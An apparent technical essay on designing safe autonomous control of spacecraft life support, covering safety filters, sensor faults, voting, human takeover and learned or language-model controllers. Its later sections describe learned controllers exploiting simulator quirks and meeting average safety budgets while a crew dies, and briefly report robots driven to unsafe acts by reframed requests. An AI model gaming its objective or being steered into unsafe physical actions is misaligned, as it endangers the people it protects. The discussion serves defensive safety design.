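Hobbs and colleagues warn that a filter's guarantee, like that of Simplex, holds only if the model is accurate. If three visitors come aboard and the filter still uses the G for four people, it requires too little removal, and an agent that always removes only the required minimum lets the pressure rise above 3 mmHg. The required removal keeps increasing above that limit, so the pressure levels off at about 4.1 mmHg, as long as the plant can remove what seven people produce. In general, an error of ΔG in the crew's assumed output moves the final pressure by kΔG/α.

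*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extended the theory to systems whose behaviour differs from the model. Engineers usually handle such differences by designing for the worst case. If the cabin filter were always set for seven people, it would protect the visitors, but with only four aboard it would hold the pressure at or below 1.9 mmHg. That extra protection would use more energy or require a bigger plant.

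Predictive filters are also vulnerable to model errors, which build up over the planning period. Wabersich and Zeilinger handled this by tightening the limits for later steps in the plan. Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability rather than certainty, and it depends on a realistic estimate of the model's errors. Tighter limits also cause the filter to reject more harmless commands.

*Predictive control barrier functions*, a later paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), addresses cases where the filter can't find any plan. They say minor deviations from the model can cause this and put the system at risk. They added a second planning problem that always has a solution because its plans may temporarily exceed the limits. These plans steer the system back to where the original filter works. However, people may be exposed to unsafe conditions during the recovery, and the method has been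 shown only in numerical examples.

### When the equipment responds late

The cabin formula assumes that the plant delivers a new removal rate immediately. Suppose the pressure is 2.8 mmHg, the plant is removing the required 0.15 kg an hour, and someone starts to exercise hard. If the plant takes 15 minutes to respond, the pressure rises by about 0.3 mmHg in that time and passes the limit. Setting the filter's limit at 2.7 mmHg would allow for the delay, provided the plant could then keep up with the exercise. This lower limit would raise the minimum removal rate at a pressure of 2 mmHg from 0.05 to 0.09 kg an hour.

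The overshoots in g-force on the VISTA had a similar cause. Guardrails limited the commanded force, but the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple lag in the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or modelling the response in more detail. A margin would reduce the force available to the pilot, and a more detailed model would make the filter harder to design.

Commands affect some quantities that have safety limits only through a chain of effects. For example, a command to a bed's heater changes the bed's temperature, then its removal rate, and only then the cabin pressure. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton et al., 2024) uses high-order control barrier functions for such limits. This method differentiates h until the command appears in the equation. Each extra derivative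 requires another part of the model to be accurate, and engineers have to choose another α.

### When limits conflict

When a cabin is short of power, there may be no command that meets every limit. Suppose the carbon dioxide pressure is at 3 mmHg and the battery limit leaves enough power to remove only 0.14 kg of carbon dioxide an hour. No command can both remove the required 0.17 kg an hour and stay within the battery limit, so a basic filter would find no solution.

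McQuinn and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to keep its battery charged, its temperature acceptable, its antenna pointed at the ground during contacts and its sensor away from the Sun. The filter could not always meet all these limits at once, so they gave the lower-priority limits slack variables, which are amounts by which the filter may break a limit in return for a very large penalty. At least one limit must have no slack. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for well-behaved problems, a large enough penalty of the right form ensures that the filter breaks limits only when it can't meet them all.

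Slack also helps after a failure. The penalty grows with the size of the violation, so the filter keeps the carbon dioxide as close to the limit as possible.

Someone still has to decide which limits matter more. At 3 mmHg of carbon dioxide, the crew have hours before they are in serious danger, so it may be best to protect the battery. At 15 mmHg, removing carbon dioxide is probably more urgent. A fixed ranking would be wrong in one of these cases. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype screen on which satellite operators can reorder the limits during a mission. This requires an operator to be available and to choose well under pressure. The team left tests of the screen's effectiveness for later.

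### Harms outside the limits

A filter protects people only from harms its limits cover. If carbon dioxide collects where there is no sensor, the cabin's h stays positive and the filter lets every command through. In some tests, the VISTA aircraft lost speed rapidly, and no limit covered this. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

Engineers can often limit something measurable that is linked to the harm. For example, the filter could require the sleeping-quarters fan to run at a minimum speed whenever anyone is inside. This would use power and make noise even when the air was well mixed, and it would not help if a bag blocked the vent. A sensor beside each bunk would measure the air more directly, but it would need calibration and could fail.

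Other harms come from running out of a resource. Dunlap and colleagues could not include their fuel limit in the safe set, because the filter needs fuel to enforce the other limits. Instead, when an inspecting spacecraft was about to reach its fuel limit, the system switched to a backup controller, which steered it into an orbit around the inspected spacecraft where it needed no more fuel. In that orbit, the inspector would stay clear of the other spacecraft but might break some of its remaining limits.

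The cabin's lithium hydroxide poses the same problem. A filter that never allowed the last canister to be used would block a command the crew needed, and one that didn't account for the stock could let the agent use it all on the first day. A separate rule could switch the cabin to a low-consumption plan, with no hard exercise, once the remaining canisters were only just enough for the trip home. The crew would lose some planned work, and the rule would protect them only if the estimate of the trip's length was right.

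## Detecting faults, running degraded and handing over to people

Backup switches and safety filters both act on measurements, so a faulty sensor can make both fail. If the example cabin's carbon dioxide sensor reads 23 per cent low, a filter that holds the reading at 3 mmHg leaves the actual level at 3.9 mmHg. Engineers deal with such failures through fault detection, isolation and recovery, which means noticing that something has failed, finding which part, and restoring the function. If the function can't be fully restored, the agent has to run on what still works or hand over to a person.

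### A sensor that drifts low

The space station's main air monitor is a mass spectrometer, which sorts gas molecules by mass. *International Space Station Major Constituent Analyzer On-orbit Performance* (Gardner, Erwin and colleagues, 2016) reports that launch vibration and gradual drift change the monitor's sensitivity enough to make its readings inaccurate unless operators recalibrate it in orbit. About every six weeks, the monitor samples a gas mixture of known composition. Its software divides the expected reading by the actual one and uses the result to correct later readings.

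Suppose the cabin's agent tries to hold carbon dioxide at 2 mmHg by adjusting a fan that draws air through the filter bed. Over a month, the sensor drifts until it shows 2.0 when the true pressure is 2.6. The agent keeps bringing the reading back to 2.0, so an alarm based on the reading alone would not go off.

A model of the plant can expose the drift. If the bed removes gas in proportion to both the pressure and the fan speed, the fan can remove the same amount at 2.6 mmHg with only 77 per cent of the speed it needs at 2.0 mmHg. The model calculates a pressure of 2.6 mmHg from the slow fan and the crew's usual output, while the sensor shows 2.0 mmHg. Engineers call this gap a residual, and a residual that persists suggests a fault.

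It does not yet show where the fault is. The fan would also slow down if the crew were giving off less carbon dioxide, or if a new bed worked better than modelled. Other measurements distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | Portable monitor | Crew's oxygen use | Reading on a known gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor has drifted low | Higher than the main sensor | Normal | Too low |
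| The crew are producing less gas | Agrees with the main sensor | Below normal | Correct |
| The bed works better than the model assumes | Agrees with the main sensor | Normal | Correct |

*Evaluation of a Portable Carbon Dioxide Monitor* (2000) describes a crew who felt ill while working in the station's first modules in May 1999, with symptoms that suggested a local build-up of carbon dioxide. The only monitor aboard was fixed in one place, so the crew had no second reading to compare, and NASA ordered a portable one. Symptoms can also serve as a crude check on a sensor. According to ISHN (2014), a safety trade magazine, NASA researchers found that the odds of a crew member reporting a headache doubled with each extra 1 mmHg of carbon dioxide. If a sensor read 0.6 mmHg low and carbon dioxide rose by that much as a result, the odds would rise by about half. That is too weak a signal to diagnose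 anything, but several headaches in a week would be a good reason to check the sensor.

Diagnostic software can also learn from examples of failure. *A Diagnostics Model for Detecting Leak Severity* describes a machine-learning system that learns to diagnose leaks from tests in which simulated cabin air passed through a carbon dioxide bed, both in normal operation and with faults. Jones summarises a 1992 argument that models of how the equipment works are preferable because diagnosis based on past failures cannot discover failures caused by a design flaw or a change in the environment.

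Once the agent has identified the sensor as faulty, it can multiply the readings by 1.3 to correct them, or switch to another sensor. If there is no other sensor, it can estimate the pressure from the model for a while. But even if the agent knows the removal rate exactly, a 10 per cent error in the crew's assumed output makes the estimate drift by about 0.07 mmHg an hour. After eight hours, the estimate could be wrong by nearly 0.6 mmHg, as much as the faulty sensor was. The agent should therefore lower its switching threshold as the estimate gets older.

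### Missed faults and false alarms

The agent also needs a rule for how large a residual must be before it acts. Suppose the agent checks the residual once a minute and, with a healthy sensor, the residual varies randomly from check to check with a standard deviation of 0.1 mmHg. A fault then makes the sensor drift low by 0.02 mmHg a day.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms | Time for the drift to reach the threshold |
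|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mmHg | About two a day | 15 days |
| 0.4 mmHg | About one every three weeks | 20 days |
| 0.5 mmHg | About one every six or seven years | 25 days |

Raising the threshold quickly eliminates false alarms, but each extra 0.1 mmHg lets the drift go undetected for about five more days. Averaging an hour of readings would allow a lower threshold because random errors mostly cancel, but it wouldn't remove errors in the model. If the crew have a quiet day and give off 10 per cent less gas than the model assumes, a working sensor will appear to read 0.2 mmHg low all day.

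The right threshold depends on what happens after the alarm. A residual of 0.3 mmHg might be enough to trigger a test of the sensor on a known gas, since the test takes few resources. Waking the crew should require stronger evidence. Even the test uses up a limited supply of gas, though. In April 2016, Gardner and colleagues expected the station's bottle of test gas to run out the following January. On the EO-1 satellite, a false alarm about an image that was ready caused some analysis to be lost, but in a cabin a false alarm could shut down equipment that the crew need.

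### Voting and common-cause failure

A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is right. That is enough if the system can safely stop. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two such cases from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs continued to disagree. Swedish railway signals turned red if their two programs gave different results.

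A fail-operational system usually needs a third channel, so that two can outvote a faulty one. For sensors, taking the middle reading works well. If three sensors show 2.0, 2.6 and 2.7 mmHg, and the lowest is faulty and drifting down, the middle reading stays at 2.6 however far it drifts. The average would be 2.4 and would keep falling.

Engineers often justify duplicate equipment by multiplying probabilities. If each of two channels has a 0.001 chance of failing during a mission, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

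0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both, such as a power cut or a bad batch of parts. The chance becomes

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand. The shared causes account for more than 99 per cent of it. A third channel exposed to the same causes would barely reduce the figure, whereas halving the shared fraction would nearly halve it.

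On 4 April 2016, three of the pressure sensors in the station's air monitor began to give false values at once, and the monitor's self-test shut it down. Gardner and colleagues report that the sensors were fine but that one amplifier in their shared electronics had failed after 15 years. A vote among the three sensors would not have helped, because the same failure affected them all. The station had a second monitor, but it had failed to start in December 2014 and the crew had not yet had time to investigate. Neither monitor worked until the main one was fitted with new electronics three days later.

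### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software never wears out, and identical copies of a program all contain the same mistakes. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority result. If the teams' mistakes are independent, voting should mask nearly all of them.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Twenty-three of the versions were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed.

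Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures had been independent. Eight versions failed at once on two cases. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is untrue at limited precision. Others had overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Each shared fault that the researchers had analysed involved versions from both universities.

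Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who attributed the results to a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In a UCLA study of six programs, he and his colleagues found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, and one more identical pair after acceptance.

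Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA study counted identical faults, but voting fails when programs fail on the same input. Different faults can cause this, and some did in their own experiment. They also say the UCLA specification dictated the algorithms and so left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA study of 20 programs also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, and it is their best evidence because one of their critics, John Kelly, took part in it. The critics could still be right that a better process would reduce shared failures, since nobody had compared processes in a controlled experiment.

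Voting greatly improved reliability in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and they never claimed it was useless, though the dispute can make it sound that way. Single versions failed on average in 7 cases out of 10,000, while groups of three failed in 4 out of 100,000. Had the versions failed independently, the individual failure rates imply that groups of three would have failed in about one case in a million. A safety argument that assumed independence would therefore have overstated the system's reliability by a factor of nearly 40.

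*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, against about 115 expected. Majority voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from a single bad program, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. Voting could not remove a geometrical mistake that many of the programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

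Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single AI model achieved less than 30 per cent. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models share more of their errors.

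Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence either, at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need. Designers do better to look for shared causes of failure and remove them. In the cabin, that could mean pairing a mass spectrometer with an infrared sensor and giving each its own power supply, calibration gas and software.

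### Running degraded

After a failure, the agent should choose the mode that keeps the crew alive longest, given what still works. Suppose the cabin's main plant has failed, leaving NASA's newer amine scrubber and 45 kg of lithium hydroxide. The scrubber removes 3.7 kg of carbon dioxide a day at 2 mmHg. The four crew members produce 4.16 kg a day if they exercise and 3.64 kg if they don't.

| Mode | How long it lasts |
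|---|---|
| Scrubber alone, no exercise | As long as the scrubber works |
| Scrubber, with canisters absorbing the excess, normal exercise | About 90 days |
| Canisters alone, no exercise | About 11 days |
| Canisters alone, normal exercise | About 10 days |
| No removal | About 18 hours to reach 14.9 mmHg |

Cancelling exercise is just enough to let the scrubber keep up, and it saves the canisters for a second failure. On a long mission, the crew would eventually lose bone and muscle, so the agent might start with this mode and bring in the canisters later. Letting the carbon dioxide rise would save much less, because the cabin air takes up only 0.7 kg of the gas as the level rises from 2 to 5 mmHg, about four hours of the crew's output.

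When power is short, the agent also has to decide which functions to shed, and it should consider how soon losing each one would become dangerous. The example crew could safely go about 30 hours without a fresh supply of oxygen. Without a fan, carbon dioxide can build up around a sleeper much sooner. In a sealed cubic metre of air, it would rise from 2 to 14.9 mmHg in little more than an hour. Sleeping quarters are bigger and leakier than that, but the fan should still be among the last things to go off, unless the agent first wakes the sleeper and asks them to move. Experiments should go first, then water recycling if the tanks are full.

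The agent may also lose its own data or computer. The plant can reasonably hold its last setting for a short time, because the cabin changes slowly. Even with someone exercising hard and no removal, ten minutes adds only 0.3 mmHg. Holding longer is dangerous, as the ruined membranes in NASA's water-recycling trial showed, and the last command might have been "removal off" during a bed change. After ten minutes, the plant should therefore switch to a fixed timetable designed for the largest crew the vehicle can carry. This wastes energy but needs no measurements. A ventilator that loses a sensor can similarly revert to a fixed breathing rate.

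### Handing over to a person

Many designs make a person the last backup. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem with this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, including the emergencies nobody foresaw. The person must watch a system that rarely fails, but people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. When the system does fail, they must take over with skills they seldom practise and without the sense of its state that comes from running it. Bainbridge concluded that better automation can make the human contribution more critical.

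Later measurements largely support her. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds. A designer who allowed only the median time would leave half the drivers without enough. An astronaut would also have to work out what had gone wrong, which takes longer than taking hold of a wheel.

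The warning has to come early enough for the crew to complete the whole response. If a sleeping crew need half an hour to wake and find the fault, and another hour to set up the lithium hydroxide canisters, the agent would have to wake them at 1.9 mmHg, the same threshold as for a backup plant with a 1.5-hour delay.

People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day in five intensive-care units. Of the more than 12,000 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 per cent were false. The proportion of false alarms could be higher in the cabin. With a threshold of 0.3 mmHg and one real sensor drift a year, the crew would hear about 700 false alarms for every true one.

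Loss of skill is harder to measure, and it does not affect every skill equally. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments, the skills pilots most need when they take over. In medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. For the cabin, the obvious precaution is for the crew to run the plant by hand on a regular schedule.

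On a Mars mission, the crew can't rely on Earth to take over. With a delay of 22 minutes each way, an answer from Earth takes about three-quarters of an hour, while carbon dioxide in the cabin rises by roughly 0.5 mmHg. That rise is tolerable, but a diagnosis that needed five exchanges would take nearly four hours and add 2.7 mmHg. In a sealed space of one cubic metre, a single exchange would add about 13 mmHg. Experts on Earth can help with slow faults, but a person or system aboard must have the authority to act on fast ones.

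Software may help people catch up. In *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, Beach describes an assistant that searches manuals and checklists during an emergency. Twenty-four test pilots flew a Learjet through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. The researchers were still analysing whether the assistant improved the pilots' diagnoses.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

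Two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people after Boeing relied on one sensor and expected pilots to cope if it failed. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when the angle to the airflow seemed too steep. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS responded by pushing the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it repeatedly, but the crew lost control and all 189 people aboard died. Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise its effect as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and cut power to the motor moving the tail.

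That assumption allowed only about four seconds for the response. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing's simulator tests had triggered the nose-down movement without the other warnings that a bad sensor would cause. On the real flights, the pilots also faced a shaking control column and alerts about their speed and altitude.

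In terms of the earlier calculation, this was a common-cause failure, because the fault that made the automation dangerous also overloaded the pilots who were supposed to back it up. Multiplying the chance of a sensor failure by the chance of a pilot error would therefore have greatly underestimated the chance of both happening together.

By the time of the second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, pilots had been told about MCAS and how to stop it. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that moves the tail. The power then came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. A takeover procedure has to be physically possible in the conditions where someone will need it.

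Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. Two sensors are enough because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The new version also acts only once per event, and a pilot can always overcome it with the control column.

### When people override automation that is right

The MAX is also good evidence for human override. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew, flying with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the tail motor, which no monitor aboard would have done for them, and reached their destination.

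But people have also overridden automation that was right. In July 2002, two aircraft were converging over Überlingen, Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of these instructions, told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. The aircraft collided, killing 71 people. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically to cool the reactor. Operators cut the flow because an instrument led them to believe there was too much water, and part of the core melted.

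In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The tasks were low-stakes, so trained operators might behave differently. Alves and colleagues point to a related danger in aviation, where people's understanding of the aircraft's state can come to differ from the automation's representation of it.

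Whether human override is worthwhile depends partly on how often the automation is wrong. Suppose an agent makes one wrong decision in a thousand, and a person catches 90 per cent of the wrong decisions but also overrides 1 per cent of the right ones. For every thousand decisions, the person prevents 0.9 errors and makes about ten. That can still be worthwhile if the prevented error would have killed someone and the ten mistaken overrides only wasted power, but not if any of the ten could be fatal.

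The consequences of an override should therefore decide who has the final say. The crew should be able to change the agent's goals, overrule its plans and switch it off, because they may know things that its model leaves out. Switching it off should start the fixed timetable, so that carbon dioxide removal continues. Overrides that remove a protection should expire automatically, as the button-operated override on NASA's water system did after 20 minutes. No one, human or agent, should be able to open a filter bed's vent to space by command while its cabin valve is open, because they would have little time to correct the mistake. If the crew are asleep or unconscious, the agent has to act without them and return control when they are able to take it.

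## Agents that learn and agents built on language models

People wrote the rules for the agents aboard EO-1 and in NASA's water-recovery test, so engineers could trace a bad decision to a particular line of a model. An agent that learns derives its rules from data or practice and stores them in the weights of a neural network, which may number in the billions. It may cope with situations its designers never listed, but it is much harder to check.

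### Limits on average and limits on every run

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the average total reward. A cabin agent might gain a point for every hour the crew stay healthy and lose a fraction of a point for every unit of energy it uses.

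The designer could also take away points whenever carbon dioxide exceeds 3 mmHg, but this only puts a price on breaking the limit. If an hour above 3 mmHg costs ten points and saves energy worth twelve, the agent learns to break it. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the limit separate from the reward. Training must

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where R is the total reward over a mission, C is the total cost, d is the budget for that cost, and E means the average over many missions. In the cabin, C could be the number of hours above 3 mmHg. A common method is to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), raising λ while the agent is over budget and lowering it while the agent is under. Training then finds the price that keeps the average cost within the budget, and the designer does not have to guess it.

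An agent can still meet a limit on the average while letting a crew die. Suppose the limit is an average of one hour above 3 mmHg per mission. Agent A goes slightly above 3 mmHg for exactly one hour on every mission. Agent B stays below it on 999 missions out of 1,000, but on the remaining mission it leaves removal off for 100 hours and nobody steps in. Starting from 2 mmHg and rising by 0.73 an hour, the pressure reaches 75 mmHg, about a tenth of normal air pressure, which can kill. That mission spends nearly 99 hours above 3 mmHg, but averaged over 1,000 missions this is only about six minutes each. Agent B is therefore well within the limit and looks ten times safer than Agent A. If the simulation stops when the crew die, it also stops counting hours above 3 mmHg, so the average is lower when the crew die sooner.

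Designers can avoid part of this problem by applying the budget to the worst missions. The worst 1 per cent of Agent B's missions include the fatal one and average almost ten hours above the limit, so a one-hour budget on that average would rule out Agent B and still allow Agent A. Designers could also cap the probability of a death at, say, one in a million missions. Training would then need about a million simulated missions, on average, to produce a single death, and the simulator would have to model that death accurately.

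A limit on every run requires C ≤ d even in rare circumstances. Safety filters and shields are designed to enforce this limit, and they succeed to the extent that their models are accurate. A cost budget can't replace a filter, but the two work well together because an agent trained with a budget should propose fewer unsafe commands, leaving the filter less to correct.

### Controllers trained to make missions last

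Machine learning researchers took an interest in life support early on. In *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (2001) argued that systems that regenerate air, water and food would need complex control because they would run with small margins and very small reserves. Jones reports that their best results came from a genetic algorithm, which builds new strategies from the most successful earlier ones. It did much better than the standard reinforcement learning of the time.

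In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Control Life Support Systems*, Klein, Subramanian and colleagues (2004) trained a controller in BioSim, a simulator that covers the crew, crops, air, water, waste incineration and power. They rewarded the controller for making missions last longer. It outperformed a controller designed by an expert, using strategies the researchers describe as unobvious.

It won by exploiting nonlinearities in the simulation, where a change in input does not produce a proportional change in output. Some of these are real, such as the level above which crops stop benefiting from extra carbon dioxide, and a good controller should take advantage of them. Others may exist only in a simulator, where a pump might switch on and off every minute without wearing out. The score does not separate the two kinds, so only a trial on real equipment could show how much of the advantage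 would remain.

Quasny and Pyeatt (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Control of a Simulated Life Support System*, trained an agent to run only the water recovery system. Missions grew longer until they ended for reasons other than lack of water, which was a success by the paper's own measure.

Mission length is also an incomplete goal. If a simulated crew can survive at either 2 or 9 mmHg of carbon dioxide, a controller rewarded only for mission length gets no extra reward for keeping the air cleaner. A simulator also contains only the faults that someone put into it, so a controller trained without the power and network failures of NASA's water-recovery test would have had no practice in handling them.

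Later work divided the job among several learners. *Application of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning to RLSS Material Circulation Control System* (2004) argues that one central controller may not cope with the uncertainties of a habitat's plants, people and ageing machines. Jones reports that Nakane and colleagues combined multi-agent learning with an automatic scheduler between 2010 and 2015. In their simulations, the scheduler made the overall plan and the learners ran the individual subsystems. The learners could learn most of what they needed during operation, but they had to practise for emergencies beforehand. When a subsystem malfunctioned, the combined system responded after a lag.

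Jones concluded in 2019 that decades of such research had not significantly improved the control of life support in space. He expects future systems to borrow from general progress in AI rather than from life-support research. His conclusion is a fair reading of these results, since all of the learned controllers were shown to work in simulation and the space station kept its conventional ones.

### Where designers put a large model

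The general progress Jones had in mind has since produced language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and can read instructions, write plans and call other software. Designers of physical systems can put a language model in three main places.

| Role | What the model produces | What an error must get past |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | A diagnosis or a suggestion | A person with time to check it |
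| Planner | Goals or a sequence of steps | Fixed control code that checks each step |
| Direct controller | Valve positions, fan speeds or thrust | A safety filter or backup controller, if there is one |

Boeing has prototyped a language model on space-grade hardware, mainly to act as an adviser. When a spacecraft is out of contact, the model is meant to summarise a fault and suggest fixes. Boeing also foresees AI carrying out limited, tested actions under safety rules before contact resumes.

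*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) illustrates the planning role with an autonomous electric vehicle that reports an overheating battery. A generative model suggests a possible cause, such as repeated fast charging in hot weather, and proposes to fetch more temperature data, run a simulation and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is too high. A verifier compares the proposal with known hazards. An execution gateway checks every parameter and runs the simulation first. If the predicted risk exceeds the limit, a supervisor program authorises the power reduction, which is reversible. If any check fails, the system takes no action and calls a person.

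Nowaczyk says the same design would suit industrial robots or clinical decision support with minor changes. A cabin would need at least one major change. A failed check would have to start a backup controller or a fixed timetable, because the air plant cannot wait for a person.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) proposes a similar division for steering spacecraft. A small general-purpose model translates instructions in ordinary language into PDDL+, a formal language for planning problems. Software then screens the plan against constraints, and a verified shield guards the spacecraft's actions. The formal language avoids the ambiguity of English, so a program can check the plan, but the check does not show that the translation captured what the person meant. For example, the model could translate "Keep the crew's air clean tonight" into a limit on the one sensor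 in the main cabin, and every later check would then enforce the wrong goal.

Neural networks can also help conventional planners without replacing them. Pavone (2026), in *AI-based autonomy for aerospace systems*, describes using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to give a trajectory optimiser a good first guess. The optimiser still does the final calculation, so a poor guess should mostly just slow the calculation down.

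Space tests so far have used neural networks built for one job. Advanced Space reported in 2024 that a network aboard CAPSTONE, a small spacecraft sent to the Moon, had designed a manoeuvre, which a separate onboard check then validated. An earlier attempt had hit a software failure, which unintentionally tested the error handling. Stanford researchers used machine learning to guide Astrobee, a cube-shaped flying robot, inside the space station. Stanford's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) calls this the first demonstration of its kind. The neural network that pointed a satellite for the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2026 went furthest, because it controlled the spacecraft's orientation directly. These results provide little evidence about language models, which take far more varied inputs and produce far more varied outputs.

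There is less evidence on language models that control physical equipment. Boeing's prototype addresses whether a model can run on space hardware but does not measure how often the model's diagnoses are right. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers attacked robots controlled by language models and found that changing how a request was framed could lead the robots to act unsafely. The paper also describes how a medical agent might invent a patient's symptoms and recommend a dangerous treatment, but this is a warning, not a trial result. None of this work put a language model in charge of equipment keeping someone alive.

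### Solo, an announced example

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans to use an autonomous agent called Solo as the planner. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) quotes a company statement that Solo will sit above deterministic flight software, which always responds to the same input in the same way. Solo will first run in shadow mode, and AstroForge plans to give it control in 2027. The company says its Autonomy-1 mission, due to launch that year, will be the first to run from separation to completion without any commands from the ground.

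In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, Gialich says the company's flight software must keep a spacecraft within its thermal and power limits and handle hardware failures. He adds that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and turn "spacecraft healthy" into "spacecraft unsafe". If the flight software under Solo keeps these duties, a bad plan would still have to get past it.

This is still a plan, and Solo has not yet controlled a spacecraft. Even a successful flight would be limited evidence that Solo is safe, because operating without commands from the ground measures independence, and a mission on which nothing went wrong would hardly test the safeguards. A record of how often the flight software rejected Solo's commands, and what Solo did next, would be more useful. The spacecraft can also fall back on a safe state because nobody will be aboard.

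### Safe systems from unsafe agents

Bellay and colleagues note that engineers can examine every response of a simple, deterministic agent, but not of an agent built on a generative model. They point out that hospitals and airlines have the same difficulty with people. These industries manage unavoidable human error partly by training individuals and partly by designing the system around them, with clear roles, checks and ways to limit the damage. Bellay and colleagues argue that AI developers have concentrated on training the agent and should give the surrounding system the same attention.

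To show that the comparison is useful, the paper looks for a counterpart to each of twelve common causes of human error. Fatigue corresponds to a task with more information than the model can process, which can cause it to overlook a safety instruction. Lack of communication corresponds to an agent that never receives a relevant reading. The paper therefore recommends giving each agent a narrow role, passing large subtasks to separate agents, restricting each agent's commands to a small formal language that other software can check, and having the agent work out the consequences of a whole plan before starting.

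Checking a whole plan matters because steps that are acceptable on their own can be dangerous together, and a check that looked at one command at a time might pass them all. In the cabin, an agent could save energy by letting the carbon dioxide pressure reach 2.8 mmHg, which is acceptable if the backup plant is warm and can start within 15 minutes. It could turn off the heaters in the backup's beds, which is acceptable if the pressure stays below 1.9 mmHg and nobody exercises hard. It could also approve a hard exercise session, which is acceptable at 2.5 mmHg with a warm backup. If it does all three and the main plant fails, the pressure rises by 1.8 mmHg an hour and reaches 5.5 mmHg in the hour and a half before the backup takes effect.

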